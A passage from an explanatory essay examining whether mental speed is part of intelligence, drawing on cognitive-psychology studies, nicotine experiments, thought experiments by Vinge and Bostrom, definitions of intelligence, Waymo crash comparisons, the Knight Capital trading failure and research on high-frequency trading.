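Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, tried to separate the two with a different model, in which evidence for each answer builds up separately and the first total to reach a threshold wins. They could then calculate two quantities:

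- overall speed, the average rate at which evidence builds up for both answers
- efficiency, the rate for the right answer minus the rate for the wrong one

Suppose one person gathers 3 units of evidence per second for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, while another gathers 5 and 3. The second person has twice the overall speed (8 units per second instead of 4) but the same efficiency, because the difference between the two rates is 2 for both people.

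Weigard and colleagues applied both models to more than 10,000 people, most of them children of nine or ten. In the main tasks, people saw a series of pictures and had to say whether each one matched a target or the picture two places earlier. Across all the tasks, drift rate correlated with efficiency at 0.59 to 0.89, and with overall speed at 0.14 to 0.35. In the two large samples, efficiency on the harder picture task explained about 20% of the variation in a broad score of mental ability. Overall speed explained less than 1% in every comparison.

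On this evidence, what Löffler and colleagues call speed is mostly skill at picking out relevant information. According to *Composite reaction time and variability correlate with whole-brain white-matter characteristics*, drift rate usually tracks accuracy and the steadiness of a person's reactions more closely than it tracks average reaction time, which supports this reading. The dispute continues, however. Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, describe one camp that thinks attention tests measure little besides processing speed, and another that thinks speed and attention contribute separately to reasoning. If drift rate depends largely on attention, the two camps may be giving different names to some of the same ability.

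Even the figure of less than 1% doesn't show what faster neurons would do. Weigard and colleagues also used noise to set their unit of measurement, so if everything in a brain sped up by the same factor, their model would estimate a lower threshold and the same overall speed. No measure of this kind can isolate a living person's equivalent of a computer's clock speed.

### Slower on the hard puzzles

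In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) found that people with higher intelligence scores were faster on tests of simple speed but spent longer on the pattern puzzles they got right. The 1,176 young adults in the study had each taken a test of up to 24 puzzles, arranged from easy to very hard, with no time limit. The number of puzzles a person solved had a correlation of 0.72 with their typical time per correct answer. If intelligent people simply ran the same mental process faster, they would have finished the hard puzzles sooner as well as the easy ones.

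This is partly because the test stopped after five wrong answers in a row, so only good solvers reached the hardest puzzles, which take the longest. To control for this, Schirner and colleagues compared people's times on each puzzle separately. Higher scorers answered the first eight puzzles faster and the remaining sixteen more slowly.

Guessing may explain some of what remains, because the comparison includes only correct answers to multiple-choice puzzles. A weak solver who gets puzzle 20 right has often guessed, which takes little time, while a strong solver has more often worked it out. Motivation may matter too, since some of the low scorers may have been quick because they gave up. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) reviews studies in which people with more ability or more motivation spent much longer on difficult problems.

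Schirner and colleagues then looked for a mechanism by simulating the brains of 650 of the participants. Each simulation divided the brain into 379 regions and connected them according to a scan of that person's nerve fibres. They adjusted the balance between excitation and inhibition on each connection until activity in the simulated regions rose and fell together in almost the same pattern as in the real brain.

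Each simulated brain drove a small decision circuit in which two groups of neurons, each standing for one answer, competed. When the input from the rest of the brain was weaker and more synchronised, the circuit took longer to decide and was right more often. Weaker input also made the circuit's memories harder to overwrite, which should help with a puzzle that requires holding one partial answer in mind while working out another. On average, the simulations of people who had solved more puzzles were slower and more accurate.

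The researchers had set the excitatory neurons in every region of every simulated brain to fire at the same average rate of four times a second. None of the simulated people had faster neurons than the others, so the differences in decision speed came from how the regions influenced one another. If real brains work in a similar way, a person's thinking speed may be a very poor measure of her neurons' speed.

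The simulations offer a possible explanation but little evidence that it is correct. The average synchrony between regions in people's real brains had a correlation of only 0.13 with their time on the puzzles, accounting for less than 2% of the variation, and almost no correlation with general intelligence. The strong correlations between the simulations and the test scores, about 0.7, appear when the researchers average the data within groups of people, which removes most individual differences. They also depend on which regions drive the circuit. Of 90 possible pairs of regions, 57 reproduced the link between puzzle scores and slower decisions, but only 19 reproduced the link with accuracy. Schirner and colleagues acknowledge that a potentially infinite number of other mechanisms could fit the data.

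In his own experiment, Gonthier gave people Raven's matrices, a well-known set of pattern puzzles, with different amounts of time pressure. Even when everyone had ample time to finish, a time limit made people speed up from the first puzzle, and by more than they needed to. They used poorer strategies, and their accuracy fell by about a third of a standard deviation, equivalent to five IQ points. The loss remained when he compared answers that had taken the same time, so hurrying seems to change how people think as well as how long they think. A faster mind would have less reason to hurry, and might avoid this loss of accuracy under deadlines that people find stressful.

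### Speeding people up with nicotine

None of these correlations shows that speed causes intelligence. Good health or well-insulated nerve fibres might make people both quicker and better at reasoning. To test causation, researchers have to make people faster and then check whether their reasoning improves. They can train people, but Schirner and colleagues cite evidence that people who practise speed tasks don't get better at tasks they haven't practised. Researchers can also use nicotine, which shortens reaction times within minutes or hours.

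In *Smoking and Raven IQ*, Stough, Mangan and colleagues (1994) gave sixteen people half of a difficult set of Raven's matrices in a session with smoking and the other half in a session without. The participants solved 0.875 more puzzles on average when they had smoked, equivalent to about six IQ points.

The sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of one IQ point to a gain of 13. The improvement is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which doesn't allow for the possibility that smoking lowers scores. People also know whether they have just smoked, and those who expect a cigarette to help them think may try harder after one.

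Withdrawal could produce the same result without any real improvement. A smoker who misses her usual cigarette may find it hard to concentrate, so smoking might only bring her back to normal. Bates and Eysenck (1994), in *A comparison of the information processing rates of non-smokers and cigarette-deprived smokers*, found some evidence against this. In a study of 88 people, smokers who had gone at least two hours without nicotine did not differ significantly from non-smokers in reaction time or the other measures. But two hours may be too short for withdrawal to set in, and smokers differ from non-smokers in many other ways.

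Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, ran a better-controlled experiment with nicotine patches. It was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the testers knew who had received the drug. The researchers measured speed by having people memorise a short list and then judge whether a given item had been on it. Nicotine shortened both reaction times and the delay before the P3, a brain wave that appears roughly a third of a second after a person notices something relevant. The drug therefore seems to have sped up some of the mental work as well as the finger movement, but it had no effect on intelligence test scores.

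Schubert and colleagues conclude that speed doesn't cause intelligence, and that some structural property of the brain probably affects both. Their experiment deserves more weight than Stough and colleagues' because it rules out participants' expectations as an explanation. But a nicotine patch releases the drug through the skin over many hours, while a cigarette produces a sharp peak within minutes, so even equal total doses could affect the brain differently.

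The effect of a given dose also varies between people. The review *Nicotine and Cognition in Cognitively Normal Older Adults* describes an experiment with nasal sprays containing 1 or 2 milligrams of nicotine. Younger adults showed no benefit on average, but within each age group nicotine helped those who initially performed worst and impaired those who initially performed best. An average effect of zero on intelligence scores could similarly result from gains for some people and losses for others.

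A more basic problem is that a small increase in speed should produce only a small increase in scores. Suppose the link between four-button reaction time and test scores in Der and Deary's 30-year-olds were entirely causal, and a drug made people 20 milliseconds faster. That is 0.28 standard deviations of reaction time, so their scores should rise by 0.28 × 0.44, or 0.12 standard deviations, which is less than two IQ points. Detecting this reliably would take about 100 people, each taking a very consistent test with and without the drug. A null result is therefore much better evidence against a large effect than against one of this size. By the same calculation, the six-point gain after smoking would require people to react 65 milliseconds faster, which seems a large effect for a cigarette to have.

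These experiments can show even less about a mind that runs a thousand times faster. A thousandfold speed-up equals about 142 successive speed-ups of 5%. If each added six IQ points, the total gain would be about 850 points, which is absurd. It would be just as wrong to conclude from a null result that a thousandfold speed-up would add nothing. For someone with an hour to solve a puzzle, a 5% speed-up is like having three more minutes, and a thousandfold speed-up is like having about 1,000 hours. She might well solve a puzzle in that time that she couldn't solve in 63 minutes.

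Speed may also help people in a way that wouldn't carry over to faster hardware. Gonthier mentions the theory that quick people reason well because they can use information in working memory before it fades. If every part of a brain emulation ran a thousand times faster, memories would also fade a thousand times faster, so the emulation would get through the same number of steps before forgetting something as the original person did. Even if speed does cause some of the differences in intelligence between people, running an emulation faster might only save time.

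### A dog's mind at high speed

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used a thought experiment in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) to separate speed from intelligence. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. Vinge clearly expected the answer to be no, though he added that the dog's mind might do better if it were cleverly rewired first.

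The example works because a dog seems to lack abilities that extra time would not supply. For instance, it can't put an idea into a sentence and then examine the sentence, so it can't check an argument however long it has. Nobody has run the experiment. Dogs collectively live through hundreds of millions of years of experience every year and have not discovered arithmetic, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because each dog's learning is lost when it dies, while Vinge's dog would keep a thousand years of it.

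In his 2014 book, Bostrom similarly distinguishes speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence, a system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He thinks such a system could solve problems that a merely fast mind could not, for practical purposes, solve directly. But he also argues that each kind could eventually create the other. For example, a fast enough mind of human ability would have time to design a smarter one.

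The quality of thinking can matter far more than its speed. Someone guessing one password per second would need three billion years to try all of the roughly 95 million billion strings of 12 lower-case letters, and someone a thousand times faster would still need three million. But a person who realises that the owner used the names of her two children might guess the password within a minute. When the difference in quality is smaller, speed can make up for it, as with the small chess network that needed 10 to 100 times as many searches to play as well as a larger one.

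The physicist David Deutsch thinks we can't learn much about human minds from the example of the dog. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood, limited only by speed and memory, which technology can extend. If he is right, no mind could be better than a human one in the way a human mind is better than a dog's, and speed would matter far more than Vinge and Bostrom suggest.

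Deutsch's argument is plausible about what people could understand with unlimited time, since a person with enough paper can follow any computer program by hand, one step at a time. But a person can follow every step without understanding the whole, and a method that takes a million years doesn't help someone who has a week, so Bostrom's distinction still matters for minds with realistic amounts of time.

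A machine can also be very fast at one task and have no ability at others. In *Should We Worry Artificial Neurons Can Now Compute Faster Than The Human Brain?*, the statistician William Briggs responds to reports of the superconducting synapses from NIST by recalling a classmate's pocket calculator in 1978. It found the cube root of 513,537,536,512 almost instantly, while a person would need at least a minute by hand. Briggs points out that this speed didn't give the calculator a mind, and that adding machines and even the abacus had been faster than people at sums long before.

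He mainly argues against the idea that fast calculation produces awareness, which is a separate question from intelligence. But the calculator is a good example for both. It performs its few built-in operations faster than any person, and running it a million times faster wouldn't let it decide which sum to do.

### Definitions with and without a clock

Whether speed counts as part of intelligence also depends on the definition. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical one that leaves out computing time. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it by adding up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

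intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × expected reward

Here *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. The agent and the environment take turns, like chess players without a clock, so an agent that needs a century for each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, gets the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it because choosing even one action exactly would require infinite computation.

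Other definitions do count time. Legg and Hutter's collection of about 70 definitions includes one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who describes intelligence as making the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient, so a system with unlimited time would not need it. In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe adapted Legg and Hutter's approach into a test that accounts for how quickly an agent acts.

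Definitions of intelligence have odd consequences whether or not they include speed. If speed is ignored, a machine that takes a billion years to reply to a greeting could be the most intelligent thing in existence. Including speed means that moving a program to a faster chip makes it more intelligent, even though its answers stay the same.

Designers of human intelligence tests must also choose whether to reward speed. According to Gonthier, some tests give bonus points for quick answers, on the view that if two people get the same puzzles right, the faster one is more intelligent. But the creators of Raven's matrices opposed time limits. They compared a timed test to a high-jump competition in which everyone must start at the lowest bar and has only a few minutes to jump, so the best jumpers might run out of time before reaching a bar that tested them.

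### When a faster mind can solve more

The case for counting speed as part of intelligence is strongest when time is limited, because a mind that finds the answer too late hasn't usefully solved the problem. Suppose a ship may be heading for a reef ten minutes away, and its navigator needs an hour to work out the ship's position from the stars. If she thought more than six times faster, she could finish in time to save the ship, using the same knowledge and methods.

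A lifetime also limits how much thinking a person can do. A mathematician has no chance of finding a proof that would take her 2,000 years of thought, but at a thousand times the speed she could find it in two years. She could also fit a century of study into about five weeks, and then approach the problem with knowledge she would never have time to acquire at normal speed. Speed can therefore turn into something like quality, but only in a mind that can keep learning, and Vinge's dog would probably stop learning anything useful long before its thousand years were over.

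One way to describe both speed and quality is to measure how many problems a mind can solve with different amounts of time. Suppose a quick mind can solve at most 60% of a set of puzzles, and a careful mind can solve 95% but needs ten times as long to approach its limit. If each mind's share of solved puzzles rises quickly at first and then levels off, these invented figures give:

share solved = limit × (1 − e^(−time ÷ *T*))

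where *T* is one second for the quick mind and ten seconds for the careful one.

| Time per puzzle | Quick mind | Careful mind | Careful mind, ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 52% | 17% | 82% |
| 10 seconds | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| 60 seconds | 60% | 95% | 95% |

A tester who allowed two seconds per puzzle would conclude that the quick mind was far more intelligent than the careful one, while a tester who allowed a minute would conclude the opposite. Running the careful mind ten times faster raises its score from 17% to 82% under the two-second limit but adds almost nothing under the one-minute limit. Running the quick mind even a thousand times faster would not raise its score above 60%.

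## Fast automated decisions in driving and trading

In driving and stock trading, events limit the time available to decide, and machines already decide faster than people can. Records from these fields cover real decisions in which errors can kill people or lose money. But a driverless car also differs from a human driver in its attention, sensors and caution, so its crash rate alone isn't enough to determine how much its decision speed matters.

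### One second at 50 kilometres an hour

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 13.9 metres every second. If a child steps into the road and the driver takes one second to react, the car travels that far before it even starts to slow down. Braking takes further distance:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose the child is 20 metres ahead and the car brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 8 metres per second every second.

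| Delay | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 27.8 m | 39.8 m | 50 km/h |
| 1 second | 13.9 m | 25.9 m | 35 km/h |
| 0.5 seconds | 6.9 m | 19.0 m | Stops in time |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.4 m | 13.4 m | Stops in time |
| 0.001 seconds | 0.01 m | 12.1 m | Stops in time |

Cutting the delay from one second to half a second saves the child. Cutting it further makes no difference here, just as language models gained almost nothing from extra speed once their answers met the deadline. Even a driver with no delay needs 12 metres to stop, so reacting a thousand times faster than the one-second driver prevents a collision only if the hazard appears between about 12 and 26 metres ahead. If the hazard is nearer, reacting faster can still soften the impact. If the child were 10 metres away, the car would hit her at 21 kilometres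 an hour instead of 50.

Caution can make up for slow reactions. A driver who takes one second to react at 40 kilometres an hour would stop in 18.8 metres, slightly less than a driver who takes half a second to react at 50.

### What the crash records compare

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, publishes how far its cars drive, so researchers can calculate their crash rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving across eleven types of crash. Several of the study's researchers work for Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

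The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, has since made its own comparison. People report only about half of their crashes to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), while driverless companies had to report even slight scrapes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the descriptions of the driverless crashes and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported.

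One study counted 64 Waymo crashes in 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. People driving in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though this figure is based on two crashes.

Some kinds of crash depend on a driver's reactions more than others:

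| Crash | Waymo (per million miles) | People (per million miles) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% |
| A vehicle behind hits it | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% |
| Side-on or at an angle | 0.46 | 1.18 | −61% |
| No other vehicle involved | 0.08 | 0.54 | −85% |

When another vehicle hits a Waymo from behind, the driver behind is the one who needs to react. Unless Waymo's 40% lower rate for these crashes is due to chance, it must come mostly from something other than Waymo's own reaction time. Its cars may brake more smoothly or drive on safer roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

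Researchers can partly correct for the choice of roads by comparing how often a car hits the one in front with how often it is hit from behind, since heavy traffic creates more chances for both. Among human drivers the ratio is 1, because every two-vehicle rear-end collision has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit. For Waymo it is 2 to 13, or 0.15. Jang used the same method on crashes from all the driverless companies that report to the US road safety regulator. In crashes serious enough to cause a clear injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, the ratio was 0.12, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.23. The ratio would be too low if driverless cars caused others to hit them by braking abruptly, but Jang found no sign of this in rear-end crashes.

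By this measure, driverless cars are roughly one-sixth to one-eighth as likely as people to run into the vehicle in front. But a slow-reacting driver who never glanced at a phone and always left a long gap would also do well. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh told Claims Journal (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026) that Waymo's cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as IIHS knows, don't speed. These differences probably explain much of the 85% reduction in crashes involving no other vehicle, since a sober driver at a sensible speed rarely needs fast reactions to stay on the road.

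One of Jang's results fits early braking better. When two vehicles travelling straight ahead collided on crossing roads, the driverless one was stationary at impact in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles. Some of these cars may have braked to a halt just before the collision, and others may already have been waiting.

### The same crashes with an attentive driver

Waymo's researchers built a computer model of a human driver who never looks away, which helps separate the effects of reaction time from those of inattention. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares this model with Waymo's software in reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017.

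The software replaced one driver at a time, for a total of 91 simulated roles in 72 crashes. Of these roles, 52 were drivers whose unexpected action, such as running a red light, led to the crash, and 39 were drivers who had to respond to such an action.

Whenever the software got into an emergency, the researchers ran the same emergency with the human model in control. The model represents a sober driver who is always watching the danger and who brakes or swerves once enough evidence of it has built up, much as in the diffusion model. It starts from the position and speed that Waymo's software had chosen, so both drivers benefit equally from the software's caution.

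| Outcome | Simulated roles |
|---|---|
| Ordinary driving avoided the emergency | 72 |
| Both drivers avoided a collision in the emergency | 10 |
| Only Waymo's software avoided it | 2 |
| Neither avoided it | 4 |
| Another vehicle hit the car from behind | 3 |

Waymo's software therefore avoided 84 of the 91 collisions, and an equally cautious, fully attentive person would have avoided 82. Caution and obedience to traffic rules prevented most of the collisions. In all 52 roles where the original driver had initiated the collision, the software avoided it simply by not doing what that driver had done.

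Reacting early mattered more in the 16 emergencies. The software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the human model removed 84%, so the remaining risk was less than half as large with the software. In three of its six collisions, the human model had not begun to brake or swerve before impact. Scanlon and colleagues identify earlier response as the main reason the software did better.

An earlier response could also come from better sensors rather than faster computation. A sensor that measures speed directly may detect that an oncoming car has started to turn before a person looking straight at it could. The simulations included delays in the software's sensing and planning, but the researchers did not run the most direct test of thinking speed, which would be to use the same sensors with a slower computer.

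Sixteen emergencies is also a small sample, and Waymo supplied both the software and the model of human reactions. A different model could widen or narrow the gap. The company now assesses its cars with a newer one, which Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) describe in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A fast reaction helps a car because the decision to brake is usually right. On 1 August 2012, a fast automated system at the American stockbroker Knight Capital repeated a wrong decision. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, reconstructed the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

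Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight began installing new software on its eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new software reused the signal that had once switched on an old function, Power Peg. The signal activated the new function on the seven updated servers, but it still activated Power Peg on the eighth. When 212 customer orders arrived there with the signal, the server repeatedly sent out smaller orders without checking how many shares it had already traded.

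In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's automated trading system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, and it later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

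The total damage from an error like this depends on three quantities:

damage = cost of each bad decision × bad decisions per second × seconds until someone stops it

The average trade involved about 100 shares and cost Knight about $115, but the server made nearly 1,500 trades every second. A clerk making the same mistake by hand every ten seconds would have completed 270 trades in 45 minutes and lost about $31,000 at the same average loss. The clerk's loss would actually have been smaller, because Knight made enough trades to move prices and the clerk would not have. The SEC wrote that speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

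Faster processing would not have prevented the server's error. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the software sending the trades. Each of the millions of orders repeated the same error, just as the simulated tunnel trips all relied on the assumption that two lanes were open.

People had time to prevent the failure. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, and the market didn't open until 9:30. But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

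After the market opened, people were too slow to stop the unwanted trades. The trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading automatically when the account passed it. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, and at that rate the account would have passed its limit in less than one second.

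Only another machine could have enforced that limit in time. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the software with those entering it. Such a check needs very little intelligence, but it has to run about as fast as the system it monitors. Speed can therefore limit the damage from errors as well as increase it, provided the check doesn't rely on the same faulty information as the system.

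Knight's failure is a single extreme event, so it can't show how often automated traders make mistakes or whether people would make more. The SEC also credits automated trading with speeding up execution and lowering some costs.

### Racing to be first

Even when trading software works properly, much of the benefit of speed comes from beating somebody else. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim compared two investments that follow the same index of 500 large American companies, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price rises in Chicago, the New York price should rise too, but for a moment somebody in New York is still offering to sell at the old price. The first trader to accept makes an almost certain profit.

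These opportunities typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 milliseconds by 2011, because competition had made traders faster. The typical profit from each opportunity hardly changed.

The winner of such a race discovers nothing new, because every fast trader can see the Chicago price. If the winner had been a millisecond slower, a rival would have made the same trade and corrected the New York price a millisecond later. The money that firms spend on faster cables and computers therefore buys society only a tiny gain in price accuracy.

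Budish and colleagues also show why the race hurts the traders who offer prices to everyone else. Suppose ten equally fast firms see the news at once. One of them has an offer at the old price and tries to cancel it, while the other nine try to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the firm's cancellation is processed first only 10% of the time. If all ten firms became a thousand times faster, that firm would still lose 90% of these races. To cover its losses, it has to charge ordinary investors a wider gap between its buying and selling prices.

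"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" proposes that exchanges collect orders and process them together, for instance every tenth of a second. A trader one millisecond faster than the rest would then have an advantage only if news arrived in the last millisecond of an interval, which would be 1% of the time. The rest of the time, traders would have to compete on price.

Other economists find that fast trading makes prices more accurate. In *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014), Jonathan Brogaard, Terrence Hendershott and Ryan Riordan found that fast traders on the Nasdaq exchange tended to buy before lasting price rises, sell before lasting falls, and trade against temporary pricing errors. Their trades predicted price changes a few seconds ahead. This is good evidence that fast traders move prices in the right direction, but it doesn't show how much later prices would have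 corrected if every trader had been slightly slower.

*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), by Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld, came closer to an experiment. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange automated the publication of its price quotes a few stocks at a time, which made trading by computer easier in some stocks before others. For large companies, the change narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, making trading cheaper for investors. This result is compatible with the findings of Budish and colleagues, because investors gained when computers took over work that people had done slowly, but may gain very little when one computer beats another by a millisecond.
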